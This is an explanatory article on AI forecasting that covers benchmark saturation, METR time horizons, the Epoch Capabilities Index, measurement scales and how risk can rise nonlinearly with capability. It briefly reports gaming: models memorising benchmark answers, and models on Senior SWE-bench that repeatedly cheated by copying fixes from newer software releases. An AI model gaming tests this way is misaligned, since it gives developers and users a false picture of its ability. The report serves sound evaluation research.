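# Capability ceilings and nonlinear risk in AI forecasting

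## The two claims and the three curves behind them

Capability ceilings and nonlinear risk are two ideas in AI forecasting, which estimates what future AI systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. The first idea, the slowdown claim, is that progress slows as AI systems near the top of a test or the limits of the method behind them. The second, the nonlinear-risk claim, is that danger need not rise in step with ability, so a small further gain may add much risk or almost none. Either claim can be true while the other is false. Forecasters encounter them together because people often take slowing gains in test scores as a sign that danger is levelling off too.

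After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the magazine New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown in AI progress. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that the New Scientist reporter, when asked which tests lay behind that judgement, named two. On MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the three models scored zero, 67% and 93.4%. After GPT-4, neither score could rise by as much again. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test that did have room for a large gain, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

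Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to people who expect catastrophe from AI. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sacks's argument was narrower than his declaration. In the full post, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he granted that the models were improving strongly, but argued that the leading ones clustered around similar results and kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one of them had begun to improve itself and leave the rest behind.

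That is evidence against disasters in which a single system pulls far ahead, but it has little bearing on those that don't require a leader. If five companies sell systems that could each help an attacker, the attacker can use any of them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control over AI, said in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of the others interviewed had moved their expected dates back slightly but were still concerned.

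Policy may have changed as well. Shortly after Sacks's post, President Trump let the chip maker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which export controls had blocked. Obsolete presents the two events together, but their order does not show that one caused the other. Somewhat better evidence comes from a think-tank researcher, who told the Financial Times that the administration's new push to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a changed view of how likely a sudden take-off was.

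### Terms

Most of the definitions here agree with the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), compiled with guidance from more than 100 experts.

- Capability is what an AI system can do, and how well, under specific conditions. Example: finding and repairing a fault in an unfamiliar program, with the means to run the code.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Example: HumanEval.
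- A score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system gets right. Example: GPT-5's 93.4% on HumanEval.
- The error rate is the share of tasks the system fails, or one minus the score. Example: 6.6% for GPT-5 on HumanEval against 33% for GPT-4, a fivefold fall.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Example: two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.
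- Risk is the probability of a harmful outcome combined with how severe it would be. Example: a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, which comes to an expected loss of $10 million a year.
- Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Example: if a criminal group would break into 2 hospitals in 100 unaided and 3 in 100 with the system's help, the system adds 1 in 100.

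The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the AI system's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one of them may be higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

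The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of capability. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Marginal risk is hard to judge because it depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues include the AI models already in circulation in the baseline for a new model. Ten successive releases can then each add little risk, even if together they add a great deal compared with a world that had none of them. Obsolete raised this worry about the downloadable models that OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5. OpenAI concluded from its tests that these models might marginally increase biological capabilities without substantially advancing the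 frontier. Obsolete argued that a series of such steps could still lead to a model able to guide someone through starting a pandemic, and nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

### Effort, capability, score and risk

Statements about AI progress and danger depend on three different curves, and a forecaster who draws only one has usually assumed the shapes of the other two.

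The effort curve shows how capability changes with effort, meaning computing power, data, money and researchers' work. Charts often plot time instead of effort. The curve's future shape is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think that between now and 2030, progress could plausibly slow or level off (for instance, because of a shortage of data or energy), continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply because AI systems speed up AI research.

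The score curve shows how test scores change with capability, and it depends on the test as much as on the AI system. It flattens when the system has few tasks left to get right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 tests for language models, uses the word saturation for the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. In slides on that study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) called saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that they have settled a question about capability.

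A rising benchmark score can exaggerate gains in capability, just as a flat one can hide them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the test. That would raise scores without raising capability. Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) described models that scored higher on particular benchmarks but no longer brought the large practical gains of earlier generations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps suggest that tidy test tasks overstate what AI systems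 can do, at least in research work as people actually do it.

The risk curve relates capability to risk. Many of the factors that shape it lie outside the AI system, including who can use the system, what permissions it has and how good the defences are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that an improved model does not automatically gain broader permissions, greater reliability or more influence in the world. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, likewise want risk models to go beyond isolated measures of capability and trace how people, institutions and technology together produce harm.

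*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to estimate points on the risk curve. It compares the total risk from cyberattacks without AI help, with the AI of the time, and with a hypothetical system that has saturated the tests. Nearly all of its attack models had more risk with existing AI than with none, and the saturated system raised the total further. However, for one kind of attack on large infrastructure, the estimators consistently judged that existing AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. All these figures come from expert judgement, some of it simulated by language models, rather than from counts of real attacks.

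A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show where a model sits on the risk curve either. Within about two months of the release of Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts with internet access scored. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the result but cautioned that saturating such tests does not necessarily make a model dangerous.

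Each curve can change shape without the others because different people and events affect it. A better training method changes the relation between effort and capability. If test designers add harder questions, the score curve shifts at once, even though no AI system has changed. If software companies fix the weaknesses that attackers rely on, the same capability carries less risk.

### A worked example

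Suppose that the capability of the best AI system, on some agreed scale, rises by one unit a year for four years. Suppose also that there is one popular benchmark and one possible harmful event, a break-in at a payment network that would cost $1 billion. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Capability | Score | Error rate | Yearly chance of break-in, steep case | Yearly chance of break-in, flat case |
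|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 3 | 88% | 12% | 0.90% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 5% | 2.70% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5 | 98% | 2% | 8.10% | 0.28% |

The benchmark score gains 23 points in the first year and 3 in the last, although capability grows by one unit in both. Someone who follows only the benchmark would conclude that progress has nearly stopped. In the steep case, the chance of a break-in triples with every unit of capability, and the expected yearly loss rises from $1 million to $81 million. More than half of that increase comes in the final year, when the score barely moves.

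The flat case changes only the risk curve. The break-in now also requires hardware that only a few suppliers sell, and they check their buyers carefully. More skill helps the attackers at first and then hardly at all, so the expected loss levels off at about $2.8 million. The capability and score columns are the same as before, so someone who read the benchmark and announced in year 4 that the danger had levelled off would be right in the flat case but wrong by a factor of 29 in the steep one. A perfect measure of capability would not have helped, because the two cases differ only in how capability turns into harm.

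Both the steep case and the flat case are nonlinear. If risk had stayed proportional to capability, it would have reached 0.50% in year 4, five times its starting value for five times the capability. The steep case ends far above that figure and the flat case well below it, so knowing only that a curve is nonlinear is no reason for alarm or comfort. Some curves also climb steeply for a stretch and then level off. Whether a curve counts as steep also depends on the units used to measure capability, and in practice there is no agreed scale like the one the example assumes.

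### Three statements that sound alike

"The score is rising more slowly", "each gain takes more effort" and "capability is rising more slowly per year" are different statements, but people switch between them without noticing. In the invented example, the score slows while capability does not. Each gain can also take more effort without capability slowing per year, if the effort put in each year grows fast enough.

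Suppose that each unit of capability requires a doubling of computing power. A developer that starts with one data centre and doubles its stock each year has 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The first unit took one extra data centre and the fourth took eight, so each gain costs more, but capability still rises by one unit a year. If the developer instead adds one data centre a year, it has 2, 3, 4 and then 5, and the yearly gains shrink from 1 unit to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32. The relation between computing power and capability is the same in both cases, but capability growth slows in the second because computing power no longer doubles each year. Capability growth can also slow without any rise in the cost of each gain, if developers choose to spend less.

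Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* collected reactions to the model that included all three statements. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw "the plateau" and thought scaling up was coming to an end. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, spoke of "diminishing returns", which is a statement about cost. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was describing the pace of capability gains when she called the model "somewhat above-trend".

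Barnes had the better evidence on pace. By METR's estimates, which Obsolete quotes, the time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It grew by a factor of 33 in the first jump and 27 in the second, and Obsolete acknowledged that this suggested a relative slowdown. But the first jump took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell slightly, from about 6.7 months to 6.1. METR puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, so this difference means little, but the figures show no sign of a slowdown. METR also reports on its page of measurements that it has no evidence that the exponential growth in time horizons is slowing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that bear on AI research are also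 getting harder to measure.

GPT-5 was a poor test of diminishing returns. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 100 times as much computing power as their predecessor in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but that GPT-5 did not. A modest gain from a modest increase in effort is consistent with falling, steady or rising returns.

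## Why test scores flatten near the top

The invented benchmark in the worked example flattened because no score can pass 100%. Many real benchmarks flatten earlier because some of their items have wrong answer keys or faulty tests. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it allows in practice. Test designers rarely know what it is, so when scores flatten, it is hard to tell whether they have reached the ceiling or the AI systems have stopped improving.

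### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and their colleagues, calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a school arithmetic test whose answer key is wrong on 4% of questions is saturated if five systems all score about 96%. If the same systems are all stuck at about 20% on a research mathematics test, that test has stagnated, and a new training method might separate their scores again.

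Saturation is almost no evidence about the pace of progress, since a much better system would get the same score. Stagnation is some evidence that current methods have stalled, although a noisy or insensitive test can produce the same pattern. Akhtar and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to distinguish in practice, because good estimates of the ceiling and the noise are rare. Their definition deliberately leaves out human performance, because a test can still separate systems that have all passed the human level.

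### The saturation index

To measure saturation, the team computes an index from the scores of the five best systems:

1. Estimate how far chance could move each score. For a score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the effective number of items. The team sets m to the square root of the real number, n, so a 500-item test counts as if it had about 22 items.
2. Find the standard error of the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.
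3. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result is the normalised range, R.
4. Compute exp(−R²). This index is 1 when the best and fifth-best systems tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise.

An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and one of at least 0.9 as very high. An index from 0.01 up to 0.3 counts as low.

Suppose that the best system scores 80.9% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 78%. The verdict then depends heavily on the effective number of items:

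| | Effective size n^0.5 | Effective size n |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Normalised range R | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Category | very high | low |

In sampling theory, 500 independent items count as 500. The index uses the square root for a practical reason: benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full count, the largest would hardly ever look saturated. The category names can also mislead. Even with all 500 items counted, the gap between two systems would have to reach about 5 points to be significant at the 95% level. Systems 2.9 points apart therefore can't be told apart statistically, even though saturation is classed as low.

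When the team switched from the square root to the full number, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish a nearly solved test from one where systems are stuck at similar low scores. It uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best system is at the ceiling by definition. Five systems that scored between 19% and 20% on a 500-item test would get an index of 0.99. A reader has to look at the scores to see whether the test is nearly solved.

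### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

The team found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba released between January 2022 and November 2025. It added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature and kept those with clear scoring rules, text-only tasks and recent results for several models. Some additions to fill gaps brought the total to 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, language and whether its questions were public.

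Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the number of items is part of the index formula.

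Several common remedies for saturation showed no clear benefit. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Expert-compiled tests, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

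### What makes scores flatten

Apart from the 100% limit, a gap in task difficulty can flatten scores for a while. On a test with 450 tasks that take a person an hour or less and 50 that take more than a week, a steadily improving system would quickly reach about 90% by solving the short tasks. Its score would then stay near 90% for a long time and start climbing again once the system could handle week-long work.

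Faulty items lower a test's ceiling. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for them using a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It models a system's chance of matching an item's official answer as c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The lower limit, c, is roughly the chance of a lucky guess. The upper limit, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong system would match the official answer, which is close to 1 for a sound item and far lower for one whose official answer is wrong.

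Land and Bikel used results from 114 models to search almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks for those on which stronger models matched the official answer less often than weaker ones. A language model that weighed the verdicts of several others judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong official answers. Some errors came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had passed unchanged into later benchmarks. More capable systems lose points on items like these, so faulty items can lower scores as capability rises, as well as cap them.

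Training on leaked answers raises a model's score, which leaves less room for real gains to show. Land and Bikel found one possible case, a model built to rate other models' answers. It agreed with the benchmark's incorrect official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that it had learned those errors.

Test conditions also affect scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. With corrected tasks and four-hour time limits, about four times the original, it scored 92.1%. Some of the missing points had been lost to short time limits and faulty tasks. The SWE-bench Verified scores that the research group Epoch AI publishes from its own tests rose significantly in February 2026, when the group upgraded the software around the models and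 changed their token limits, which cap how much text they can process. Because of such differences in conditions, published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Most of these causes affect the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes every hidden test. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set and kept 500 that seemed fair.

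Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out why, the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in at least 82 tasks (59.4%).

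In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a valid solution that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. The other seven tasks had various problems.

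If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A score of 74.9% would then mean passing about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, an error rate of 10.4% on those tasks. A score of 80.9% would mean passing about 404, an error rate of 3.2%. The overall error rate fell by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%, but the error rate on sound tasks would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Under these assumptions, progress on the sound tasks was rapid, and it appeared to slow because scores were nearing the maximum.

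Later models scored well above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, and in June Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Anyone who had treated 83.6% as a firm limit would have been wrong by ten points within two months.

The calculation went wrong because models can pass some flawed tasks. OpenAI had described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can pass a difficult one by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the original repair. OpenAI had already seen signs of such memory when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact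 that the project had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of some tasks.

This also undermines the estimate of rapid progress. If the system that scored 80.9% had passed 31 flawed tasks, it would have solved only about 373 sound ones, with an error rate of 10.6% on those. That is no better than the 10.4% calculated for the earlier system, assuming it passed no flawed tasks. The audit shows that the benchmark hid something, but without results for each task, we can't tell how much progress it hid.

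Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main reason Mythos Preview improved. It used a Claude model to estimate how likely each solution was to be a copy, then rescored the models without the suspicious tasks. Its reference setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic acknowledged that its detectors were imperfect and that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder suspicious tasks.

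The gain in skill was probably real, because it also appeared on tests less affected by leaks. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. The size of the gain on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret, because at least ten points of Mythos Preview's score came from tasks that a competent programmer could fail through no fault of their own.

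Scores on harder coding tests were still well below the maximum. On the most difficult part of FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June 2026, though the two were only 6.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. On Senior SWE-bench, which covers work for experienced engineers, the three leading models scored between 34.7% and 39.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. Leaks were a problem there too, and Snorkel removed five tasks from scoring after models repeatedly cheated, for example by copying fixes from newer releases of the software.

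### Real failures among the label errors

Following audits like OpenAI's, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether faulty tests explain all the remaining errors. They gave several leading models samples of questions from fifteen older benchmarks, most of which people regarded as solved. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed, then corrected the answer key if it was wrong or removed the question if it was badly written. A perfect score should be possible on the cleaned sets, which they called "platinum" benchmarks.

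Faulty questions were common. The team discarded 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, including one that described ten market stalls and later referred to twenty. These counts are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the official answer.

How much of the models' failure the faults explained varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Share of errors due to faulty items |
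|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Most of the remaining errors on SVAMP were noise, as were about half of those on GSM8K, but those on Winograd were mostly real failures. Some real failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Another model often rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number.

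Cleaning also made it possible to tell models apart again. The best, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, had an average error rate of 0.75% across the non-visual categories, and the worst had 11.09%. The difference between about one error in 130 answers and one in nine matters a great deal to someone who wants to use a model unsupervised.

All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so its error rates do not apply to the systems of late 2026. More capable models made fewer mistakes in the study, which suggests that newer ones would do better. But when METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model still failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

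### Measures without an upper limit

Saturation can affect time horizons too, even though they have no maximum. METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if its tasks include some that are too hard for the model. When the model can do almost all of the tasks, the estimate can keep rising while the evidence for it weakens.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the underlying benchmark "nearly saturated". The benchmark has 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but thought that results like these still showed a large advance.

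The interval is wide mainly because the estimate depends on which long tasks are in the set. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and results, and in a January 2026 note one of its researchers stressed that the error bars are meant literally. That month METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the top of its interval was 5.5 times the central estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before METR added the tasks.

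In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its analysis choices matter. It had just corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The note tried other reasonable choices for Opus 4.6:

| Choice | Estimated time horizon, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
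| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, a better record on easy tasks lowers the estimate to 9 hours, because of the S-shaped curve that METR fits. The curve starts near 100% success on very short tasks, so when the model fails a few of them, the best fit becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks over 30 hours to correct the fit at the other end.

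Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. For tasks nobody had completed, METR relied on researchers' guesses, which were even less accurate. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks the most, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Its correction for this is rough. When METR added a similar amount of error to the data as a check, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

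Leaving out the public tasks matters because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects the 40% drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

All the alternatives in the table fall within the published interval but below the central estimate, so 12 hours may be too high. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. Without longer tasks, even a better analysis could not rule out a horizon of several days.

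## Why the same progress looks fast on one scale and slow on another

Even with exact measurements, a forecaster would have to choose a unit. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with nearly 11 between GPT-3 and Opus 4.5. Lewis (2026) makes the comparison in minutes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and argues that no existing scale can show how fast AI is improving.

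### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by asking which changes to the numbers lose no information. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* gives the modern definitions:

| Type | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | places in a race | any that keep the order | which is higher |
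| Interval | degrees Celsius | y = a + bx, with b above 0 | also how two gaps compare |
| Ratio | minutes, dollars | y = bx, with b above 0 | also how many times larger |

Warming from 10 to 20 °C is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30 °C, and both are increases of 18 °F. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

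The statement "risk is not linear in capability" compares gaps in capability, so it requires at least an interval scale. In the steep case of the earlier worked example, the yearly chance of a break-in tripled with each unit of capability. If we relabel the five capability levels 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 instead of 1 to 5, the AI systems and their order stay the same, but the chance of a break-in becomes 0.1% times the capability number, which is a straight line. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of labels, neither "steep" nor "proportional" describes the AI systems themselves. Risk can't be relabeled as freely, because probability has a true zero and a fixed unit.

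### From scores to log-odds

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a score of 88%, that is ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99. The shrinking gains of the earlier worked example, with a score of 99% added, look different after conversion:

| Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Error rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
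| 50% | | 0.00 | | 50% | 2 |
| 73% | 23 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 88% | 15 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 12% | 8.3 |
| 95% | 7 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 5% | 20 |
| 98% | 3 | 3.89 | 0.95 | 2% | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 1% | 100 |

In log-odds, the first four gains are almost equal, and the last is smaller only because a full unit would have taken the score to 99.3% rather than 99%. The increase in the average number of tasks per failure grows with each step, from 1.7 in the first to 50 in the last. Someone who corrects every mistake by hand may care most about the error rate, which falls by one percentage point in the last step. The number of tasks per failure doubles in that step, which may matter more to someone who wants to leave the system alone for as long as possible.

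Near the top of the scale, log-odds can make a few lucky guesses or faulty items look like a large advance. On a 500-task test, five more successes raise the log-odds by 0.04 from a score of 50%, but by 0.70 from a score of 98%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds.

Both scales also depend on the test. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, according to the data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The spread of difficulty matters too. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with a thousand questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to changes near that difficulty and insensitive elsewhere, whereas a test with varied questions covers a wider range but gives noisier results. The choice of questions therefore partly determines when scores rise quickly. *AI benchmarking has a y axis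 problem*, an earlier forum post, considers a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, which had 300 problems. The jump might reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or a single new skill that made 60 similar problems solvable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare AI systems that took different tests, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method resembles item response theory, the branch of exam statistics that Land and Bikel used to find faulty questions. Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each whole benchmark as if it were one question:

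score = σ(α(C − D))

- The score is the share of the benchmark's tasks that the AI system gets right.
- C is the system's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability of a system that would score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the tasks are all about equally difficult, so that a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score.
- σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

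The log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so each unit of capability adds α to them. A system whose capability rises from D to D + 1 and then D + 2 scores 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with slope α = 1, and 50%, 88% and 98% on one with slope α = 2.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 5 to every C and every D leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every α. The team therefore set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

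The choice of zero and unit for a capability scale is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar capability estimate to adjust AI prices for quality, notes that neither choice affects its price index. Epoch AI goes further and calls its capability index linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

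### The time-horizon equation

METR's time horizon rests on an equation of the same form, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted to each AI system's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the system's chance of completing a task.
- t is the task's length in human working time.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon.
- β is a slope for that system, which shows how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
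- σ is again the logistic function.

When t equals h, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. A system with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones.

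In this equation, log h corresponds to capability and log t to difficulty. The main difference from Epoch AI's index is that METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks, while Epoch AI infers it from AI systems' results.

Ho and colleagues estimated that a system's horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its score on the index, so a steady rise in C means exponential growth in the horizon. Which model lies halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore depends on the scale. On the index, the halfway point is about 2.13, close to OpenAI's o1-mini at 2.16. In minutes, the formula gives about 4 for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5, with a midpoint of about 92. That matches o4-mini, a later model with a C of 2.47.

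| Scale | What equal steps have in common | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | the same number of extra tasks solved | depends on the mix of tasks and stops at 100% |
| Log-odds | the odds of success grow by the same factor | magnifies noise near 0% and 100% |
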